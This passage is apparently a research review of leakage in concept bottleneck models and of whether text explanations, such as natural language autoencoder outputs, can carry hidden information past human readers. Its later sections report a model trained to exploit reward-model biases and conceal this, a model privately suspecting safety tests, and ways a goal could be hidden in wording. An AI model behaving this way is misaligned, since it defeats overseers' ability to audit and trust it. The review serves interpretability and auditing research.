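| c1 | c2 | y | Activation for c1 | Concept at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Absent |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Absent |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Present |

Checking whether the activation is above or below 0.5 always gives the correct value of c1. But the activation is 0.1 only when y is 0, so it also provides all 0.811 bits of information about y. Half a bit of that information comes from c2, which a reader who sees only the label "c1" has no reason to suspect.

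This also interferes with corrections. Suppose the head relies on this activation alone and answers 1 whenever it is above 0.2. When c1 is 0 and c2 is 1, the head receives 0.3 and correctly answers 1. If a person then sets the activation to 0 to confirm that c1 is absent, the head answers 0, which is wrong even though the person and the model agreed about c1.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on this same OR task. With λ = 1, the activations for c1 already varied with c2 and y, although the model predicted the concepts about as accurately as one without leakage. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of those activations looked more like that of y than that of c1.

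The plain meaning of a concept layer is its list of yes-or-no answers, but the head also extracts information from the exact numbers. This extra information corresponds to hidden content in text. With text, someone has to decide which passages mean the same thing, whereas two sets of concept values mean the same thing if applying a threshold gives the same answers.

Researchers identified the problem soon after the design was introduced. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, credits two studies from 2021 with the discovery. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to show that an encoder can name a concept accurately while relying on features that don't belong to it. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that a head can extract information about other concepts or the answer from continuous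 activations.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, an activation carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. For concept i, their score is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

In interconcept leakage, the activations for two concepts carry more information about each other than the true concepts do:

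ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)))

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a model's overall scores are averages over its concepts. A single leak can raise both scores. In the OR example, the concepts-task score for c1 is (0.811 − 0.311) / 0.811, or 0.62. If the activation for c2 is always exactly 0 or 1, the interconcept score for the pair is 0.5 / √1.5, or 0.41, even though the true concepts are independent.

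Parisini and colleagues tested whether the scores predict anything useful by comparing them with the results of an intervention. They replaced every activation with the true value of its concept and measured how far the model's accuracy fell below that of the same kind of head trained on true concepts. If the activations represent only the concepts they are named after, there should be no shortfall.

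Across eight datasets, the correlation between this loss and the concepts-task score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant in all eight. Its correlation with the interconcept score ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant in five. An earlier measure did worse than the concepts-task score on every dataset. The concepts-task score's weakest correlation, 0.49, came from photographs of skin lesions, one of only two datasets with real images. That correlation accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so a low score there offers little reassurance.

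Leakage can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. In one comparison on computer-generated pictures of shapes, two models that differed only in λ both named every concept and classified every picture correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, classification accuracy stayed at 100% for the model with the larger λ and fell to about 33% for the other. The second model's yes-or-no answers about the concepts had been correct, but its head depended on the exact numbers behind those answers.

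Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different quantity:

I(y; ĉ | c)

This measure counts only what the activations reveal about the answer beyond what all the true concepts together reveal. In the OR example it is zero, because c1 and c2 already determine y. It is therefore suited to checking whether a model uses anything outside its list of concepts. Someone who wants to correct one concept at a time needs Parisini and colleagues' scores, which detect when the number for one concept also encodes another.

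Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the activations, then comparing their errors. On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell with the true amount. But they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for the true amount.

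These measures all require knowing the true concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues used a test that doesn't. They replaced a layer's activations with the model's own yes-or-no answers. This preserves the answers but removes any other information in the activations, so any change in accuracy must come from losing that information.

The researchers applied the test to robot classifiers whose concept labels or concept lists came from other AI models. Correcting the concepts had made nearly all these classifiers worse. In one case, correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Substituting the classifiers' own answers caused similar drops, so the corrections must have hurt mainly by erasing leaked information. The same drop occurred on two real datasets.

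Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, but leakage also occurs in agents. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes agents that learn to cook together in a simulated kitchen and act on estimates of named concepts. Replacing those estimates with the true values lowered the agents' performance very slightly, which indicates a little leakage. Jointly and sequentially trained agents earned about the same reward, which the researchers took as a sign that joint training wasn't exploiting the concept estimates. This is weak evidence because, as Parisini and colleagues note, sequential training is known to leak about as much as joint training.

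### Why training produces it

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the training objective, which requires each activation to contain information about its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In principle, an activation could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective. Extra information usually improves the model's answers, so training tends to add it wherever the activations can hold it.

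Parisini and colleagues identified four conditions that worsen leakage. One is a small λ, which only weakly penalizes the encoder when its activations differ from the true concepts. Raising λ reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero. When λ was above about 10, training often failed. On one dataset, only three of five runs at each high setting reached 90% accuracy, and on another, leakage rose again.

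Extra information can also get in when a concept's representation has more capacity than the concept needs. Recording whether a bird has a black wing takes one bit, but a probability between 0 and 1 can hold much more. Models that used logits, which are unbounded numbers, leaked more than models that used probabilities, even at their best settings.

Concept embedding models go further and give each concept a whole vector. When earlier researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts from such a model's training on birds, its accuracy stayed essentially the same. The vectors evidently carried information beyond the concepts that remained.

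Leakage also increases when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade, which describes how aggressive the tumor looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept on the list covers this. The model can then learn to encode signs of spread in the number for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change the model's information about the spread.

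To test this, the researchers removed concepts from five datasets and trained models at three levels of λ. Leakage was higher with the shorter concept list in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Cutting the bird concepts from 112 to 22 lowered the best accuracy the researchers could get using the true concepts from 100% to about 84%, so training strongly rewarded the models for getting the missing information some other way.

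The remaining condition is a head that is too simple. Developers often choose a linear head, which gives each concept a fixed weight and adds up the results, because people can read the weights. If the real rule depends on combinations of concepts, a linear head can't represent it, so the encoder works out the combinations and stores them in the activations. Using a linear head raised leakage in seven of nine comparisons, so making the last step easier to read made the concepts less trustworthy.

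### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to use hard concepts, converting each activation to yes or no before the head receives it. In the OR example, 0.1 and 0.3 both become 0, and the leak disappears. Parisini and colleagues treat models with hard concepts and independent training as free of leakage by definition. But Makonnen and colleagues report that Mahinpei and colleagues still found some leakage with hard concepts, though less.

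Differences in training may explain the disagreement. An encoder's mistakes can follow a pattern related to the answer, and a head trained on the encoder's output, unlike one trained only on true concepts, can learn to use that pattern.

Preventing leakage lowers accuracy whenever the concepts don't fully determine the answer. Almudévar and colleagues measured this loss on five tasks, deliberately leaving relevant features off the concept list. On pictures of simple colored objects, where the listed concepts gave little information about shape, models that passed only yes-or-no concepts to the head identified about 30% of the shapes. The ordinary concept bottleneck model identified all of them, which it could do only by leaking extra information through the concepts.

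Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty that reduces I(ĉ_i; x | c_i), the information an activation carries about the input beyond its own concept. They add noise to the activations and, for a yes-or-no concept, pull each one toward a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Any variation around the target increases the penalty, so training discourages variation that the concept doesn't explain.

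They then estimated how much the activations still revealed about the relevant features left off the list. The figures below show this as a percentage of the uncertainty about those features.

| Task | Unlisted information, ordinary model | Unlisted information, strongest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object shapes (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
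| Object shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty worked very well on the artificial pictures but removed little of the extra information from the everyday photographs. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy isn't bad, because it shows that the model has stopped relying on features outside its list. Their argument is reasonable for the artificial tasks, where the concepts alone couldn't have produced the original accuracy.

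On Shapes3D, the weakest setting of the penalty cut the measured amount of unlisted information to 2.5% but left accuracy at 100%. The concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy, so the activations must still have carried the shape itself. The measurement missed this because it covered only the colors of the floor and walls. An auditor who tests for only a few kinds of leaked information can therefore get a nearly clean result from a model that still depends heavily on leakage.

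The penalty made corrections more reliable. On some tasks, ordinary models made more mistakes as researchers corrected more of their concepts, while models with a weak or medium penalty improved most, especially when only some concepts had been corrected.

A richer list of concepts addresses the cause directly, since information that the list already covers is less likely to leak into other concepts. It also helps with errors that correcting the concepts can't fix. In one of Skirzyński and colleagues' experiments, the concept list came from a sample of robots with only six of the ten possible foot types. Robots with the other four types made up 40% of the test set, and no concept described their feet. Even with every concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

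A concept embedding model encoded the missing foot shape. A simple classifier trained on the vectors for the unfamiliar robots recovered it with 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, and the model itself made little use of the information. So a readable layer can contain leaked information that has little effect on the answer, which is a reason to test what a model uses as well as what its activations contain.

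A richer list of concepts requires more labeling, because people have to judge every concept for every training example. Many developers have AI models do the labeling instead. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested several such systems, using the same concept names as human experts. On pictures of shapes, one system did almost as well at the task as a model trained on correct labels (0.96 against 0.99), even though it was much worse at recognizing the concepts (0.31 against 0.99).

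Another test measured leakage by comparing how well the activations for the least relevant concepts predicted the answer with how well those concepts' true values did. On photographs of celebrities, one system with automatic labels scored 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.41 for a model trained on human labels. But on birds, the systems with automatic labels scored at most 0.02 and the human-labeled model scored 0.10, so automatic labels don't always leak more.

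Debole and colleagues suspect that a long enough list of concepts can carry information about the answer even if the concepts mean nothing. Earlier tests of these systems on birds had used up to ten thousand concepts written by a language model, and the systems were less accurate when Debole and colleagues restricted them to 112 concepts that experts had chosen. If they are right, adding concepts can improve accuracy without making the answers any easier to explain.

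Developers can also accept that a list of concepts will be incomplete and add a declared side channel, a set of unnamed activations that the head receives alongside the concepts. Havasi and colleagues, as summarized by Makonnen and colleagues, proposed a channel of yes-or-no values. Such a channel is a side path in this report's terms, but a visible one. Because it is separate from the concepts, an auditor can switch it off and see how much the answers change. Almudévar and colleagues suggest combining such a channel with their penalty, which would keep extra information out of the named activations while preserving accuracy. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may come to rely on the channel so heavily that it bypasses the concepts, which would make it equivalent to an opaque network.

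### The dispute over benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can identify every relevant concept in advance. Without leakage, a model with an incomplete list has to be inaccurate, so people are unlikely to use it.

He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Suppose each activation or vector has a part that changes when someone corrects the concept and a remainder that doesn't, and let R stand for all the remainders together. The condition he calls sufficiency is

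I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

This means the remainders contain everything in the input that is relevant to the answer but missing from the concepts. The other condition, localization, requires the correctable part for each concept to be as informative about the answer as the true concept would be. If the remainders contained a second copy of the concept, for example, the head could still use that copy after someone corrected the concept.

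To achieve this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalizes wrong answers after every concept has been set to its true value. If corrections leave the remainders intact, the lowest average penalty any head can reach is the uncertainty that remains once it has both the concepts and the remainders:

H(y | c, R) = H(y | c) − I(y; R | c)

The data fix H(y | c), so training can lower the penalty only by raising I(y; R | c). The term therefore pushes as much relevant unlisted information as possible into the remainders. Nothing directly enforces localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it arises anyway because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the concept a correction supplies is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

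His main experiment used bird data and only 22 of the 112 concepts. He compared a leaky model, which had 500 additional unnamed activations, with an independently trained model that had none.

| | Leaky model with the extra training term | Independently trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at naming species | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Accuracy at recognizing concepts (AUC) | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The leaky model also responded better to corrections. Both heads were linear, so he could compare which activations had the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model and the model without leakage shared 4.31 of the top five. Two models trained with different random seeds shared about as many (4.45), but a leaky model trained without the extra term shared only 2.01. He concludes that the well-trained leaky model used the concepts in much the same way as the model without leakage, and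 asks why only one of them should count as interpretable.

These results refute the claim that leakage necessarily makes a model unresponsive to corrections. The training matters, though, since several leaky models trained without the extra term hardly responded to corrections when concepts were missing. Similar results on four other datasets make a fluke unlikely, although on one of them, which had about 20 examples per class, he also tested randomly switching off 75% of the unnamed activations during training. This was meant to stop those activations from memorizing examples and to push the head to use the concepts.

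The comparison of weights is less convincing. The result held with more or fewer than five weights, but the method checks only which activations rank highest for each species, and hundreds of small weights can add up to a large effect. They seem to here, since the leaky model correctly identified 26 percentage points more of the birds with almost the same ability to recognize concepts. Someone who read its 22 concepts would learn little about how it identified those extra birds.

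Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But if a model's head receives only yes-or-no concepts, an auditor can see exactly which ones produced its answer, even if the answer is wrong because the list is too short. A leaky model's answer can also depend on information that isn't on the list.

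Whether leakage or missing concepts are worse depends on the purpose. Espinosa Zarlenga makes a good case for the leaky model when a radiologist wants accurate readings and a way to give the model hints. For an auditor looking for a wrongly learned goal, missing concepts are the main worry, because the list is most likely to omit something nobody thought of. The Pong agent's reliance on its opponent was discovered because the opponent was on the list of objects. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make it easier for models to learn shortcuts and can affect how they respond to corrections in unfamiliar conditions. He regards shortcuts as a problem for neural networks in general and doesn't answer that objection.

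### Why good responses to corrections aren't enough

Parisini and colleagues describe the response to corrections as a one-sided test for leakage. A model has leakage if correct concepts make its answers worse, but it may still have leakage if they make its answers better. Concept embedding models show how the second case can arise. For each concept, the model computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent", and a correction determines which one the head receives. During training, developers correct randomly chosen concepts to their true values.

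On two of five datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that the vector for a concept's true state held more information about the answer than the vector for its false state. Correcting a concept could then improve the answer just by giving the head a vector with more information about the answer. An observer would think the model had reasoned correctly from the concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga's training term makes the test even less informative, because it trains the model to do nearly what the test measures, which is to answer accurately when the concepts are correct. In one experiment, he took an otherwise opaque network with no bottleneck, chose 22 of its internal units to stand for the concepts, and added this term to its ordinary task training, with no penalty for wrong concepts. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units matched the concepts fairly well, with an average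 AUC of 81%. The remaining units could still carry any other information to the answer, though he presents the result as evidence for localization.

Correcting a concept tests whether the model uses that concept. To find out what else it uses, an auditor has to hold the concepts fixed and change or remove everything else. This is easy when the extra information has its own channel, as in the model with 500 unnamed activations. It is much harder in a concept embedding model, where the same vectors carry both the concepts and the extra information.

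## Can ordinary prose carry information that people miss?

A goal can be hidden in a short text. Picking one goal out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If a writer can choose between two equally natural wordings once every ten tokens, a 500-token text can carry 50 bits, five times as many as needed. Shortening the text may not be enough to prevent this, because a 20-token line can still carry 2 bits, and distinguishing the two CoinRun goals takes only 1.

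Experiments can test whether trained systems use this capacity. The most direct ones involve natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Training rewards their writer and reader for passing as much information as possible through a short text, so they are a good place to look for information hidden in wording.

### From activations to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, put a language model's activations into English. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token it processes. The method uses two modified copies of the model as writer and reader:

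1. The researchers run text through the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and record one activation, h, usually from about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The writer receives h in the place where a word would normally go, and writes an explanation, z, of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The reader, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, sees z and computes a list of numbers, R(z).
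4. Training adjusts both copies to bring R(z) closer to h.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

E‖h − R(z)‖²

The reader learns by ordinary regression. The writer learns by reinforcement learning and earns more reward the closer the reader gets. To report how well a pair does, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

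Here h̄ is the average activation. A pair scores 0 if it does no better than always guessing that average, and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. Anthropic's pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions from the text did not capture 20–40% of the variation among activations.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the writer produced nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. They therefore added a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The researchers trained the writer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reader to do the reverse. This training raised the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. A KL penalty like LangPTune's then kept the writer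 close to this starting style. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while the score rose.

The explanations describe the original model but don't control it, except when researchers feed an edited explanation back in. Otherwise, the model computes only with its own activations.

### Rewording the explanations

If the writer has put information into its choice of words, rewriting the text without changing its meaning should destroy that information and make the reconstruction worse. Such a rewrite almost directly tests the stricter condition on a bottleneck, that the reader should depend only on what the text means.

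Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, and the drops did not grow over training. Removing contradictions lowered the score a lot, as did cutting each explanation to two or three sentences. Both edits also remove information that readers can plainly see, so the large drops are not evidence of a hidden code.

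Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the test on a pair that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Denamganaï measured damage as how far a rewrite moved the reconstruction, as a share of how far it would move if the explanation came from a different conversation. Paraphrases by a model that had taken no part in the pair's training did 2.1% damage at the median, much less than Denamganaï had predicted. Scrambling the word order did 15.2%, but it also breaks the grammar, which would hinder even a reader that relied only on the text's ordinary meaning.

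About 5% of the paraphrases were exceptions to the typical result and did more than 25% damage, and a person could not identify them from their text.

These results and Gao and colleagues' check for a private code in film profiles both count against the idea that writers and readers trained together readily invent a secret vocabulary. A more obvious problem with these explanations is that much of their content is false.

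### False claims that help the reader

When the model was completing a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of the claims about a text's themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people and things and 24% of those about finer details. The false claims were usually on topic. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a real Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighboring tokens.

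The explanations are less accurate for smaller models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four pairs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the explanations' claims. Yet a separate language model, given only an explanation and ten possible continuations of the original text, picked the right continuation at least 96% of the time. An outside reader could evidently get a lot of accurate information from explanations that were mostly wrong.

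A false claim can help the reader by narrowing down what the passage could be about. If a passage is about a man called Mike and the explanation calls him James, the reader still learns that the passage names a man. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about a larger Qwen model, reports that swapping names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered the variance explained by 0.219, while changing topics and styles lowered it by 0.072. About 90% of the specific details were already false before the swap.

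Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, which suggests the reader could help catch falsehoods. But removing on-topic false claims also hurt more than removing unrelated ones, and both trends were noisy. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this pattern would be expected if the reader rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth. True claims about a text tend to be the closest, so removing them hurts most on average.

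Their broader objection is that a description can identify a state without explaining what the state does. Suppose the description is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reader may need only the first part to reconstruct the state. An audit needs the second part, but that part could be replaced with a false account of the state's purpose, and the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

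Denamganaï tested something similar with claims that could be checked against a conversation. The reader scored each candidate explanation by how closely its reconstruction matched the real activation. The true explanation scored higher than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions of itself with one claim made false, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time (chance is 50%, and the standard error is 6.7 points). Lightly paraphrasing a true explanation changed the reconstruction far more than making one claim false typically did.

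The reward can also ignore true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. With every activation scaled to length 1, the lowest loss any reader can reach is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Before the reader knows anything, the four directions cancel out, μ is zero and the loss is 2. An explanation that narrows the answer to "left or right" is true and useful, but left and right cancel out as well, so the loss is still 2 and the writer earns nothing for it.

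Some of these false details can be prevented. The forum post describes adding a reward for names and numbers that appear in the source text. Over 800 training steps, the share of names and numbers found in the source rose from 12% to 42% and reconstruction did not get worse, so the details evidently did not need to be false. But this fix requires a source text to check against, and nobody has an equivalent record of what goal a system has learned.

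### Changing behavior by editing an explanation

If an explanation describes something the model uses, editing it should make it possible to change the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the carrot couplet, where the explanation indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, adjusted related words, and had the reader turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activation at the end of the first line. When the addition was strong enough, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The edit worked roughly half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

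The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of an activation in the system prompt, then added the resulting difference to the model's activation at that point. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind.

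Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think it shows less, because the model may respond to the edit as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The state would then affect the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or something else. Someone who only wants to correct behavior could accept that uncertainty but would need a dependable effect. This effect isn't dependable, since the model's preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt and the experiment did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

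Adding the difference between two reconstructions leaves the model's own activation in place, whereas a strict bottleneck would give the model only the reconstruction. When the researchers replaced the activation in the couplet with the reader's reconstruction of the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently did when they used a layer where earlier work had located the planning. The choice of layer could therefore determine whether correcting the text in a strict bottleneck has any effect.

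### Unstated suspicions and hidden motives

Anthropic used the method to check whether models suspect that a safety test is a test. In one run of a blackmail test, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer or mention being tested, but an explanation read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the explanations referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, and 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% for real conversations on Anthropic's website.

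Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that suspicion. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged on all eleven tests they rewrote. Pushing the model's activations toward a "this is a test" direction raised the rate, and pushing them away lowered it, on all six tests where they tried both. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they point out that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would have responded in the same way.

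The percentages mean little in absolute terms, because examining more tokens would raise them. On the blackmail test, the explanations revealed suspicion less often than the model's own words did, partly because the 50 tokens examined often didn't include the passage where the model voiced it.

The auditing benchmark comes closer to the problem of a wrongly learned goal, because the researchers knew which goal the model had learned. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It was first trained on documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. It then learned to exploit 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to work out the common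 motive behind the odd behavior without seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals.

That is an improvement, though most audits still failed. The autoencoder had not trained on those documents, but its writer began as a copy of the model that had trained on them, so a mention of reward-model bias could have come from what the writer had already learned and not from the activation. An auditor might not mind, since both sources point to the motive. The layer mattered here too. Explanations from just before the model's midpoint referred to reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not what they had in common.

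### Starting from false descriptions

A replication on Qwen2.5-7B tested how much the warm start affects the explanations. The researchers started one pair from ordinary descriptions and the other from descriptions by Claude, which they had told to make every statement about the text false. They then trained both pairs in the usual way and had a newer Claude model judge which claims in the explanations were plausible, meaning true of the source text.

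| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The pair that started from falsehoods ended up almost as good at reconstruction as the ordinary pair, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. No one could tell from the final scores alone which pair wrote the more accurate explanations. Training also made the ordinary pair's claims less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in their own models, but Lek and colleagues saw unsupported claims and writing faults increase as reconstruction improved in all three open models they retrained.

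One of two proposed explanations for how false text could work so well is that a few true details supplied most of the useful information. Even when told to state only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the activation came from the point where the text ended. The researchers trained another pair using only the final paragraph of each ordinary description, which deals with that last word, and it still reached 0.67. If this is the whole explanation, the useful information is all visible to a reader, and the rest of the description has little effect on the score.

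Alternatively, the false statements may have followed a pattern. They depended on the text Claude was reading, so the reader could have learned which false statements go with which kinds of text. After training, for example, this pair described an article about strength training as a book on exercise programs. A reader that uses such a pattern is using hidden content, because it extracts facts that the words don't state. The result for the final paragraph favors the simpler explanation but doesn't rule this one out, and both could be true.

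In a related and more reassuring experiment, the researchers added the same sentence, a demand that Carthage be destroyed, to every starting description. Training removed it completely within about an eighth of the run. Because the sentence never changed, it carried no information about the activation and took up space. Training therefore seems to remove useless biases from the warm start but keep false statements that help.

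These results come from one small, fairly old model, using a fifth of the documents Anthropic used for the same model and explanations of at most 150 tokens. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61, so reconstruction may depend less on false claims in larger models. Still, one example is enough to show that a high score is compatible with almost entirely false text.

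### What a paraphrase test can rule out

If a thorough paraphrase doesn't change the reader's output, the information was not in the words, punctuation or sentence structure that the paraphrase replaced. Translating the text into French is a stronger test, because few of the original words remain.

However, a faithful paraphrase also preserves false claims. Suppose a CoinRun level contains no gems, but the agent's writer produces "collect the gem" when the agent has learned to seek the coin and "avoid the gem" when it has learned to run to the end, and its reader has learned to respond to each phrase accordingly. Rewording "avoid the gem" as "stay away from the jewel" might not change the agent's behavior, in which case the text would pass the paraphrase test. It would also satisfy both formal conditions on a bottleneck, because its meaning determines what the agent does, but it would mislead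 a person reading it.

Replacing the reader can expose this kind of arrangement. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used story and marketplace templates to build small artificial systems whose activations had known contents. In all five runs of standard training, the writer and reader came to rely on false wording. Dingeto then substituted a reader that had never seen that writer's output. For the items where a code had developed, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the drop was not simply due to a weaker reader. The result was similar when the new reader had learned from differently phrased templates.

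Dingeto did not find the same thing in Anthropic's released pair for Qwen2.5-7B. Changing a single specific claim detectably changed the reconstruction only about 2% of the time, a lower bound because the test was not very sensitive. Paraphrasing the explanation did little harm, but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the explanation. This is compatible with the large effect of swapping names in the forum post, since that experiment replaced all the specific details at once.

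The choice of paraphraser also matters. Denamganaï's paraphraser came from the same family as the writer, Qwen2.5-7B, and shared its original training. If that training led both models to associate certain phrases with certain ideas, the paraphraser could have preserved those associations without anyone noticing. Paraphrasing by a person or an unrelated model would be a stricter test.

A small message can also go unnoticed in an average. An activation contains much more than a goal, so a paraphrase could erase the goal entirely and still lower the variance explained by less than the drops that researchers consider harmless. For a system that acts on its text, a better measure is whether the paraphrase changes the behavior in question, such as where the CoinRun agent goes when the coin is not at the end of the level.

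### Learning from a text and reading it

Some information in text has no meaning for a human reader at all. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a preference through data that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves an animal, such as cats.
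2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

A student model trained on lists of numbers from a teacher model often names the same favorite as the teacher. Careful reading could not have revealed the preference, since the data consisted only of numbers. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the lists affect students built like the teacher rather than carrying a message that any capable reader could decode.

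Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile in open models. It appeared when they trained the student with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect was strongest when the addition was of intermediate size. It also depended on the prompt. In one experiment, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same standard system prompt used in training, up from 8.9% before training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA, but Cloud and colleagues found it strong and consistent when they trained OpenAI's models through the company's own service, whose training method is not public.

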